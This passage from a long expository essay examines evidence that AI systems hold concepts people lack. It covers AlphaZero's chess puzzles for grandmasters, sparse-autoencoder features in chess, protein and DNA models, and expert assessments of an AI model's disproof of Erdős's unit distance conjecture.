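All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse by chance. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. That error is too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain is more than two standard errors from zero, so it may still be real, but it is much less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues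 call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could easily work out that the natural move is usually wrong and that the answer is often a quiet one. This would raise the score on any set of AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that elite players look for non-obvious moves anyway. That may be true in their own games, but in a puzzle it still helps to know what kind of move is usually correct.

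In a suitable control, some players would study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and then take the test for another. Schut and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their student networks by training some of them on random positions. They gave each human player different concepts to cover more of them, so each of the 13 concepts was tested on only one person. Nobody knows whether a second grandmaster would have learned the same concept.

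According to the Lichess post, missing concepts probably don't explain the grandmasters' errors. It argues that a strong player often sees an idea, such as provoking the h-pawn, but rejects it after missing a critical move several steps later. Small details can decide whether an idea works, and in the bishop puzzle the queen sacrifice depends on the position of one pawn. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) similarly argues that to benefit from chess programs' recommendations, a player must often find a longer sequence of precise moves than most people can manage.

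This could well explain the low scores in the first phase. It explains the improvement less convincingly, because a dozen worked examples would hardly make a world champion better at calculating. The examples must have changed which moves the players considered, either by teaching them a concept or by giving them a general hint about the kind of moves AlphaZero tends to play.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests teaching people a machine's chess concept and then asking them whether it is present in new positions. This would be a more direct test than asking them to choose a move. Their answers would be checked against the network's, so the score would depend much less on calculation. The test would also show whether a player groups positions as the network does, whereas a player can find AlphaZero's move for a different reason.

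An experiment outside chess gives better evidence that machines can teach people, because it has the comparison group that the chess study lacks. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared human-only populations with populations whose first generation included machines, and each generation learned from the one before. In the first generation after the machines, the mixed populations earned about 405 more points per trial. By the fourth, they were still ahead by 229, with a 95% interval of 56 to 383. But the experiment measured rewards, which don't show whether people learned a new concept or just a better habit.

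### Other chess networks

Follow-up studies have mostly examined other networks rather than other players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge in game programs to teach people.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart built a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to separate what the two lines share from what distinguishes them. A classifier using these features to judge whether unseen positions came from the better line was right only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The features Poupart chose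 to show resembled familiar ideas, such as protecting a piece or threatening with a rook.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the optimization to look for six human concepts, including control of the centre, in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They tested it on standard positions and on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, making memorized openings useless. Vectors fitted to standard positions detected the concepts with 77 to 86% accuracy on standard positions and 71 to 77% on Chess960 positions.

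Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss as 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. No concept lost more than 12 percentage points with any of their three methods, and some lost fewer than 5. The loss may also come partly from the vectors, which were fitted to standard positions. Still, the network plays far worse at Chess960, so their conclusion is plausible. Schut and colleagues did not try their concepts on shuffled positions, which would be a good test of how far those concepts carry over.

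The same study found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers. Accuracy was 70 to 85% in layers 2 to 5 and fell to 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations alien. But human concepts may fade because a network close to choosing its move no longer needs to represent who controls the centre, so their disappearance does not show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced them.

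In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke nearly the whole computation of a newer version of Leela into features. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing. Two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while single neurons averaged 2.05. Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for some features and checked them. One feature responded to every enemy knight and to nothing else. Another responded to skewers, in which a check forces the loss of the rook or queen behind the king. The rule held in 71.5% of the cases where this feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases where the rule held.

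Rules of this kind can confirm only concepts that someone already has, so the mismatches are more interesting. A feature that picks out one skewer in nine may track a distinction that chess players have never named, or it may just split a familiar concept arbitrarily. To tell which, someone would have to find out what those skewers have in common and whether knowing it helps anyone play better.

### Putting the ideas into words

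Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because any description in ordinary language would resemble existing concepts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead had language models write chess ideas as short programs that return true or false for any position. They did not look inside a network. Their method, BinProp, keeps an idea if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely duplicate one already kept. It then selects three ideas to explain why Stockfish rates one move above another.

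A good explanation should be true in positions that follow the better move, and false both after a weaker move and after a good start that a later mistake spoils. The score is the lowest of the accuracies in these three cases, averaged over 100 test positions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.03 when it simply proposed explanations and 0.30 with BinProp, the best result of eight models. A program that answered true or false at random would still do better, averaging about 0.35. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5 to 70.9%.

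Any club player knows many of the ideas, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best of the eight models' selected ideas for each position, the score rose to 0.66. Using the answers inflates this score, because some of the up to 24 ideas will fit by luck. But the result suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing which familiar idea matters in a given position. Schut and colleagues explain the gap between AlphaZero and the grandmasters in a similar way. They suggest that people learn early which concepts belong to which positions, and that AlphaZero never learned those habits.

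## Searching for unnamed concepts inside language and biology models

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choice between two lines of play and worked back to a concept vector. Language and biology models cover far more than chess, and nobody knows beforehand which of their outputs depend on an unfamiliar concept. Researchers therefore often start from the network's activations, which they break into thousands of features, and then try to find out what each feature responds to. Some features match no concept that people have named.

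### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, because the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, like the one Poupart applied to a chess program, to unpack them. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes spreading the activity of 480 neurons over 20,000 features. The autoencoder rebuilds each list of activations x from a few features:

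x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the concept vector for feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. In the standard version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder calculates the activities as

f = ReLU(W × (x − b) + a)

where training sets the numbers in W and a, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces

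‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The squared term measures the error in rebuilding x. The other term penalizes activity so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The concept vectors have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the activities smaller.

Suppose a language model represents legal language by (1, 0) and French by (0, 1), and a French contract produces the activation vector (3, 3). The autoencoder can rebuild this vector from two features, each with an activity of 3, for a penalty of 6λ. It can also use one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) with an activity of about 4.2, for a penalty of 4.2λ. If French contracts are common in the training text, the autoencoder may well end up with a "French contract" feature, even though the language model represents the two properties separately.

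### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a person or a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other inputs, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score.

This procedure favours concepts people already have, because a description can use only existing words. A feature for an unnamed concept will get a vague description or the name of the nearest familiar concept. The feature then gets a low score, which makes it look like a bad feature. Even *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, defines a concept by a natural-language description.

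Another method starts from a concept, such as protein-coding DNA. Researchers average each feature's activity over stretches of DNA that code for proteins, subtract its average over other stretches, and keep the features with the largest differences. This is useful for DNA, which nobody can read by eye, but it finds only features related to concepts that researchers thought to look for.

Many units have no good description. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 means the description perfectly predicts the neuron's activity. However, single neurons are harder to describe than the features of a sparse autoencoder.

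### What an unlabelled feature might be

An unlabelled feature may be a new concept, a known concept that the autoencoder has isolated badly, or an artefact of the method.

The French contract feature is poorly isolated because it merges two known concepts. An autoencoder can also learn a feature that omits part of a known concept. If the vector for "dog" already includes the direction for "mammal", activating the mammal feature as well would add to the penalty, so that feature stays off for dogs. Researchers call this absorption. The mammal feature then appears to represent an unfamiliar category that includes cats and whales but not dogs, although it adds nothing to our knowledge of animals.

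Artefacts are easier to detect. One check is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values, because a feature that doesn't reappear is poor evidence of a concept in the network. In a 2025 study cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. In one Llama model, only about 30% of the features recurred.

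Another check is to scramble the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and train an autoencoder on the result. Simon and Zou (2024) did this with a protein model in *InterPLM*. The scrambled network had no features that matched the biological concepts they tested, but hundreds that matched single types of amino acid, the building blocks of proteins. The autoencoder could find these features because the amino acids are in the input. So even a feature with an obvious meaning may not reflect anything the network learned.

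Neither check can distinguish a new concept from a known one that was poorly isolated. To make that distinction, researchers have to show that the feature predicts something existing concepts do not. In biology, they can test such predictions in a laboratory.

### Proteins

Simon and Zou studied ESM-2, which learned about proteins by filling in missing amino acids. They extracted 10,240 features from each of its six layers and compared them with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. They scored each match by

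F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of labelled amino acids among those that activate the feature. Recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. Simon and Zou counted recall by region because the labels are much coarser than the features. One feature is active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 1 when counted by region, but would be 0.011 if counted by amino acid.

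In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 for some label, compared with at most 46 single neurons in any layer. Across layers, the labels covered fewer than 20% of the features.

The other 80% are not necessarily unnamed concepts, because databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main catalogue of short protein patterns listed only about 350 as of 2025. One unmatched feature responds to a shape that biologists call a hexapeptide beta helix, for which Swiss-Prot has no label. When Simon and Zou had Claude describe about 1,200 features, predictions from the descriptions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' real activity, and the predictions were almost as good for features without a good Swiss-Prot match. Existing vocabulary therefore captures a good deal of what the features respond to. A correlation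 of 0.72 still leaves about half of the variation unexplained, which could come from noise, careless wording or a distinction nobody has named.

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature, which responds to a pattern called the Nudix box, was highly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot didn't list the pattern but another database, InterPro, did. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a family of enzymes that cut proteins. Another feature suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, a prediction that Simon and Zou say still needs validation. The confirmed cases show that the features carry over to proteins without labels, but the concepts were already known, and a feature for an unknown concept would have no second database to confirm it.

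*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) reports features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and proposes that they reflect unknown mechanisms. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, features linked to heat resistance in small antibodies pointed to known stabilizing bonds and to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilizing. These are hypotheses until somebody makes and tests the altered proteins.

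*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* suggests a way to test unlabelled features at scale. It counts the positions at which a mutation silences a labelled feature. The higher the count, the more function the protein loses in laboratory measurements, although the autoencoder was not trained on such measurements. Researchers could do the same count for unlabelled features. If the silencing of an unlabelled feature predicted damage that no existing annotation predicted, that feature would be a strong candidate for a new concept.

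### Genomes

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the company's autoencoder for this model keeps the k × B largest activities in a batch of B inputs and sets the rest to zero, instead of using an activity penalty. The autoencoder's features matched known concepts such as the boundaries between exons and introns (the coding and non-coding parts of a gene). The exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

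Another feature responds to prophages, viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, even when the researchers scrambled the spacers' letters, so it can't depend only on recognizing viral sequences. The researchers conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses. The feature may stand for a category of its own, roughly "DNA that came from a virus or sits where such DNA usually sits", or the autoencoder may have merged two familiar categories.

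*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, the best tool in the comparison. The classifier scored higher using the same network, which suggests that the feature does not perfectly isolate the network's information about prophages.

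Lindsey and colleagues also inspected 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged but that were missing from the reference list. They judged 22 of these likely to be viral and 47 to be genomic islands or similar mobile DNA. The models may therefore be tracking mobile genetic elements, a category that is broader than prophages but that biologists have also named.

### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

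In January 2026, Goodfire used the same approach to find a disease marker. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes Pleiades, a network trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Its developer, Prima Mente, had trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of them patients. Using a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised Goodfire because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not to length.

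Goodfire then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone, using 11 measurements selected from 2,478. The table shows its results on 25 people from a separate study. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
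| Mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap a lot, so the evidence for an advantage of fragment length is only suggestive. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

If the marker holds up, people will have learned of a new and useful link between fragment length and Alzheimer's by studying the inside of a network. Fragment length itself is not a new concept, since cancer researchers already use it. But the activity of the nine features varies with length in different ways, so the network may encode finer distinctions that "fragment length" leaves out.

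### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words to understand AI systems. They think familiar labels encourage us to see human concepts in networks. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that distinguished positive from negative text. Hewitt and colleagues would label it sentiment with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

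One objection is that existing words can describe any concept, even if the description is long. The paper largely accepts this, but replies that communication would suffer if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Mathematical definitions are useful for much the same reason. The paper assumes that machines and people have different concepts, so it is not evidence that they do.

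They also propose a way to make such words. A language model stores each item of its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new token, copy its embedding e from an unrelated word, and freeze the rest of the model. They then put the token into a request x, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair it with an answer y that has the intended property. In the simplest version, training adjusts e to reduce the average of

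−log p(y | x, e)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. A version that worked better also includes the model's usual answer and makes the intended answer more probable relative to it. Prompts without the token produce the same behaviour as before.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3, a small Google model, with seven properties such as flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each token closed. For one-sentence answers, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2, so an average of 22 sentences would close half the gap. The tokens closed 92% of the gap on average, though the one for long answers closed only 36%.

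The researchers then asked Gemma what the tokens meant. It had seen no definitions, but it described the wrong-answer token as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such explanations, they put them into prompts in place of the tokens. Summaries of Gemma's replies to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. A stronger model, Gemini, wrote those summaries and may have partly inferred a token's meaning from the style of Gemma's replies.

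Single-word synonyms did much worse, but Gemma gave an odd one, "lack", for the one-sentence token. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap, and cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, though a person asked for a "lack answer" might also give a short one. Google makes both models, so shared training material could explain why the word works in both.

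The test closest to an unnamed concept used answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer, a property no English word describes. The token produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead of the token. But the researchers had defined the property by a formula, so they knew what the token was supposed to mean.

None of these experiments started from an unlabelled feature. A natural next step would be to train a token on texts that strongly activate such a feature, with ordinary texts as counterexamples, and ask the model to explain the token. If a plain English description reproduced the feature's effect, the feature would probably be a known concept or a combination of known ones. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be bad at explaining.

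### Do separately trained networks converge?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that larger models won't necessarily come to share our concepts, since systems that surpass people may move further away from those concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a contrasting view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

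Much of the evidence that models' representations converge comes from comparing neighbours. For each photo in a captioned set, researchers list the ten photos closest to it inside a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption inside a language model. If the lists share two items, the overlap is 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that average overlap rises with capability, but the highest value they reported was only about 0.16. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends this to the human brain, but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

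Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size and the way researchers combine scores from many layers both inflate similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled which items correspond and measured how similar the networks would look by chance. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, while neighbour overlap kept rising, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Larger networks agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how close they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so wider convergence remains an open question.

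*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a common measure of overall similarity, where 1 means identical structure, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the resemblance must come from the networks' shared design and inputs. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was highest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

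There is fairly good evidence that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but only weak evidence that they converge on anything more detailed. If networks and people also converge, wholly foreign concepts are less likely, roughly as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But photos and captions mostly show things people already have words for, so agreement about them is little evidence of agreement about proteins or chess strategy. Networks could also converge on a concept that people lack. If several protein models with different designs and training data all had the same unlabelled feature, it would be unlikely to be an artefact, and biologists would have a good reason to test it in the laboratory.

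## Mathematical constructions found by AI, and what experts judged new in them

Mathematicians can check a construction found by AI with a proof, whereas biologists need a laboratory to test whether an unlabelled feature that might represent a new concept predicts anything. Mathematicians still have to judge how much of the idea was already in the literature.

### Who supplied the concept in earlier systems

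Programs that form mathematical concepts are nearly fifty years old. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes two of them, AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM started from about a hundred concepts in elementary set theory and a larger number of rules for varying them, and got as far as prime numbers. People already had the concepts it reached, and Lenat's rules did much to steer the program towards them. King considers the underlying problem of how a machine can change its own representational language still unsolved.

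In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on knots. One way to describe a knot is by an algebraic quantity called its signature, and another is by the geometry of the space around it. The team trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it did far better than chance. They then checked which inputs affected its predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these three into a single quantity, which they named the natural slope, and guessed that the signature is roughly half of it. Their first version of this conjecture failed on some unusual knots, but they proved a corrected one:

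|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj depends on the shortest loops in that space, and c is a constant. The network showed that a relationship existed and roughly where to look for it, but people defined the concept.

In FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, language models write programs that construct mathematical objects, and the best-scoring programs go back to the models as examples to improve on. One of FunSearch's tasks was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction, without any three in a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In both cases, people supplied the concept, including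 the type of object and the score, and the systems found better examples. One small exception was a symmetry that the researchers had not known about, which they noticed when reading one of FunSearch's programs and then used to find larger objects.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a different distance as the unit.

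Suppose the unit distance is √65. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², the steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have this length. So do the steps you get by swapping the two numbers or changing their signs, which gives 16 steps in all. A grid of 100 by 100 points contains 72,144 pairs at this distance, compared with 19,800 pairs of immediate neighbours. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns the distance into 1.

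The steps come from factorization. Treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form with whole a and b are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a number at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying each by 1, i, −1 or −i gives the 16 steps.

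Each further prime that splits, such as 17, doubles the number of steps. But it also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to be larger, and the primes themselves keep getting bigger. When Erdős balanced these effects, he got about

n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, for some constant c. The term log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent creeps back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that no exponent fixed above 1 is possible. The best upper limit anyone has proved is about n^(4/3), which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter established in 1984. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

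On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had given a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. The model proved that for some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with individual comments from the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

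### Letting the number field grow

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, which is a system of numbers made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of the field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. A number a + bi takes two. If we also add √3, the members look like

a + bi + c√3 + di√3

and the degree is four. In this larger field, 13 splits into four factors instead of two. They form two mirror-image pairs, so there are four ways to take one factor from each pair, where the Gaussian integers offered only two. The additional choices produce new numbers at distance √13 from zero, such as (7 + i√3)/2.

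On his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives a rough calculation that shows why this helps. Suppose the field has degree D and we use t primes, each of size about T. Under optimistic assumptions, the construction needs

n ≈ T^(Dt/2)

points, and each point has about 2^(Dt/2) others at the chosen distance. Multiplying the two gives

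pairs ≈ n^(1 + log 2 / log T)

The gain in the exponent depends only on the size of the primes. Erdős kept D at 2, so he could increase n only by using more primes, and therefore larger ones, which shrank the gain. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let D grow, which leaves T unchanged. With primes of around 1,000, the formula gives a gain of 0.10 no matter how large n becomes.

The true gain is much smaller, because using large fields brings two losses. First, whole numbers in these fields can factor in more than one way, so a choice of factors may not correspond to any actual number. The proof therefore sorts the choices into classes. At least one class must contain at least an average share of them, and two choices from the same class can be combined into an actual number. Second, a given region contains fewer points as a quantity called the discriminant grows. The proof therefore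 requires fields of ever larger degree in which both losses grow by at most a fixed factor for each added degree, while the chosen primes still split completely. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed the theory that provides such fields.

Once the gain per degree exceeds the loss per degree, raising the degree compounds the difference. Bloom (2026) illustrates this in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Adding its members in pairs gives 26 different results, and subtracting them gives 25. Lists of 100 members of the set, added and subtracted entry by entry, give 26^100 sums and 25^100 differences, so there are about 50 times as many sums. The unit distance proof needs a more careful version of this argument because it has to bring its high-dimensional points back to the plane. In the simplified proof, which uses the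 single prime 101, δ is about 6 × 10^(−38).

### Why mathematicians had turned back

Will Sawin, one of the nine, worked out that the obvious generalization of Erdős's grid, taking larger and larger pieces of a richer number field, gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field you pick. In Tao's formula, too, D drops out of the exponent. So someone who tried a few fields would have found no sign that the field mattered, and no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

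Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" in which it is hard to keep one's intuition and attempts often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work in such settings for longer without getting overwhelmed.

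Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributes the long delay to several conditions never coinciding. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results could complete the argument. He credits the model with great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. He became somewhat less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction.

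Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if experts like the nine had set out to find a counterexample and spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's proof, they would have found one. But without that proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together. Noga Alon points out that many excellent researchers tried and failed. Both can be right, because most of those researchers were probably trying to prove the conjecture.

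The model's visible reasoning gives some idea of how it differed. Arul Shankar, who read it, says that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, went through many ideas quickly, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. The companion paper quotes a passage in which the model considers that an enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", so it had put the central idea into words before it had a proof. But Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of this reasoning, so the public record doesn't reliably show what led up to that passage.

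### What was already in the literature

In 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when in fact it had found existing solutions that Bloom's website did not list. This time, none of the nine knew of an earlier disproof. They did know of earlier sources for most of its parts:

- Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument to study how factorization fails in number fields.
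- Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout an infinite tower of fields.
- Coding theorists had been building high-dimensional lattices from such towers for decades.

Alon and colleagues consider the growing degree a novel ingredient and say the key novelty lies in two lemmas, one that produces many numbers of length 1 in a field and one that turns them into points in the plane. Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a human author left out such papers, she says, colleagues would assume the author had not known them and had found the ideas independently, but they cannot assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all of that work.

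Shankar's verdict is the most generous. He says current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He finds two changes of perspective in the proof: fixing the primes and varying the field, which is routine in some areas of number theory, and varying the field along a tower of growing degree, which is much less common. He also calls the proof very "human", so he is not suggesting that the idea was foreign to mathematicians.

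Daniel Litt says this is the first result from an autonomous AI that he finds exciting in itself. He compares the problem to a handful of well-known ones that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and thinks such problems are rare. He says famous problems in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, usually need new theory, and that AI had made little difference there so far, though he expected that to change. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians anything about the problem. He says it showed that number theory is much more relevant to geometry than they suspected, but didn't introduce the geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Sawin told Gizmodo, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that people had not come up with the idea but could have.

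These mathematicians mostly agree about the facts but differ over how much credit the choice deserves. The disproof is a recombination if the elements can come from anywhere in the number theory literature and the operations include letting a fixed quantity grow. By that standard, countless useless variations on Erdős's grid are recombinations too.

### Measuring a proof by the hints it needs

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, which he describes as a big relief. To him, a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. He doesn't claim that the model worked this way, and he says he would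 have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

To make the comparison more precise, he proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Since an expert could also try every possible hint, the measure is roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to finish the proof with their help. There are 1,024 possible hints of 10 bits and over a billion of 30. Gowers would also count a surprising hint as longer than it looks. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit if a proof and a counterexample seem equally likely. If experts gave a counterexample only one chance in 32, it would be worth five.

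For the unit distance problem, Alon and colleagues give Gowers's list of three hints, which I paraphrase here only in the third case:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Use number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes limited in size.

Sawin suggested the third hint and thought that an expert would probably need still more help. Gowers still thinks the hints are fairly short in total. He guesses, while "speculating wildly", that an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related question of Erdős's about how few different distances there can be between n points.

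Tsimerman's failed attempt suggests that most of the difficulty was in the third hint. He already had the first two, because a colleague had encouraged him to look for a counterexample using families of number fields, but he did not find one. He spent little time on it, so this single attempt is weak evidence.

The measure also depends on when someone applies it. The third hint is short now because mathematicians know that raising the degree is an option. In April 2026, the hint would also have had to include a reason to try it when fixed fields all gave the same bound. A good concept shortens later hints just as a lemma shortens later proofs, so the proof that introduced the concept will look easier in hindsight than it was.

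Gowers expects any remaining difference between human and AI mathematicians to be one of efficiency, and he doubts that anyone could show there is something current models cannot do in principle. He also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. The Riemann hypothesis, which was solved in November, is an obvious candidate.

### What people built on the construction

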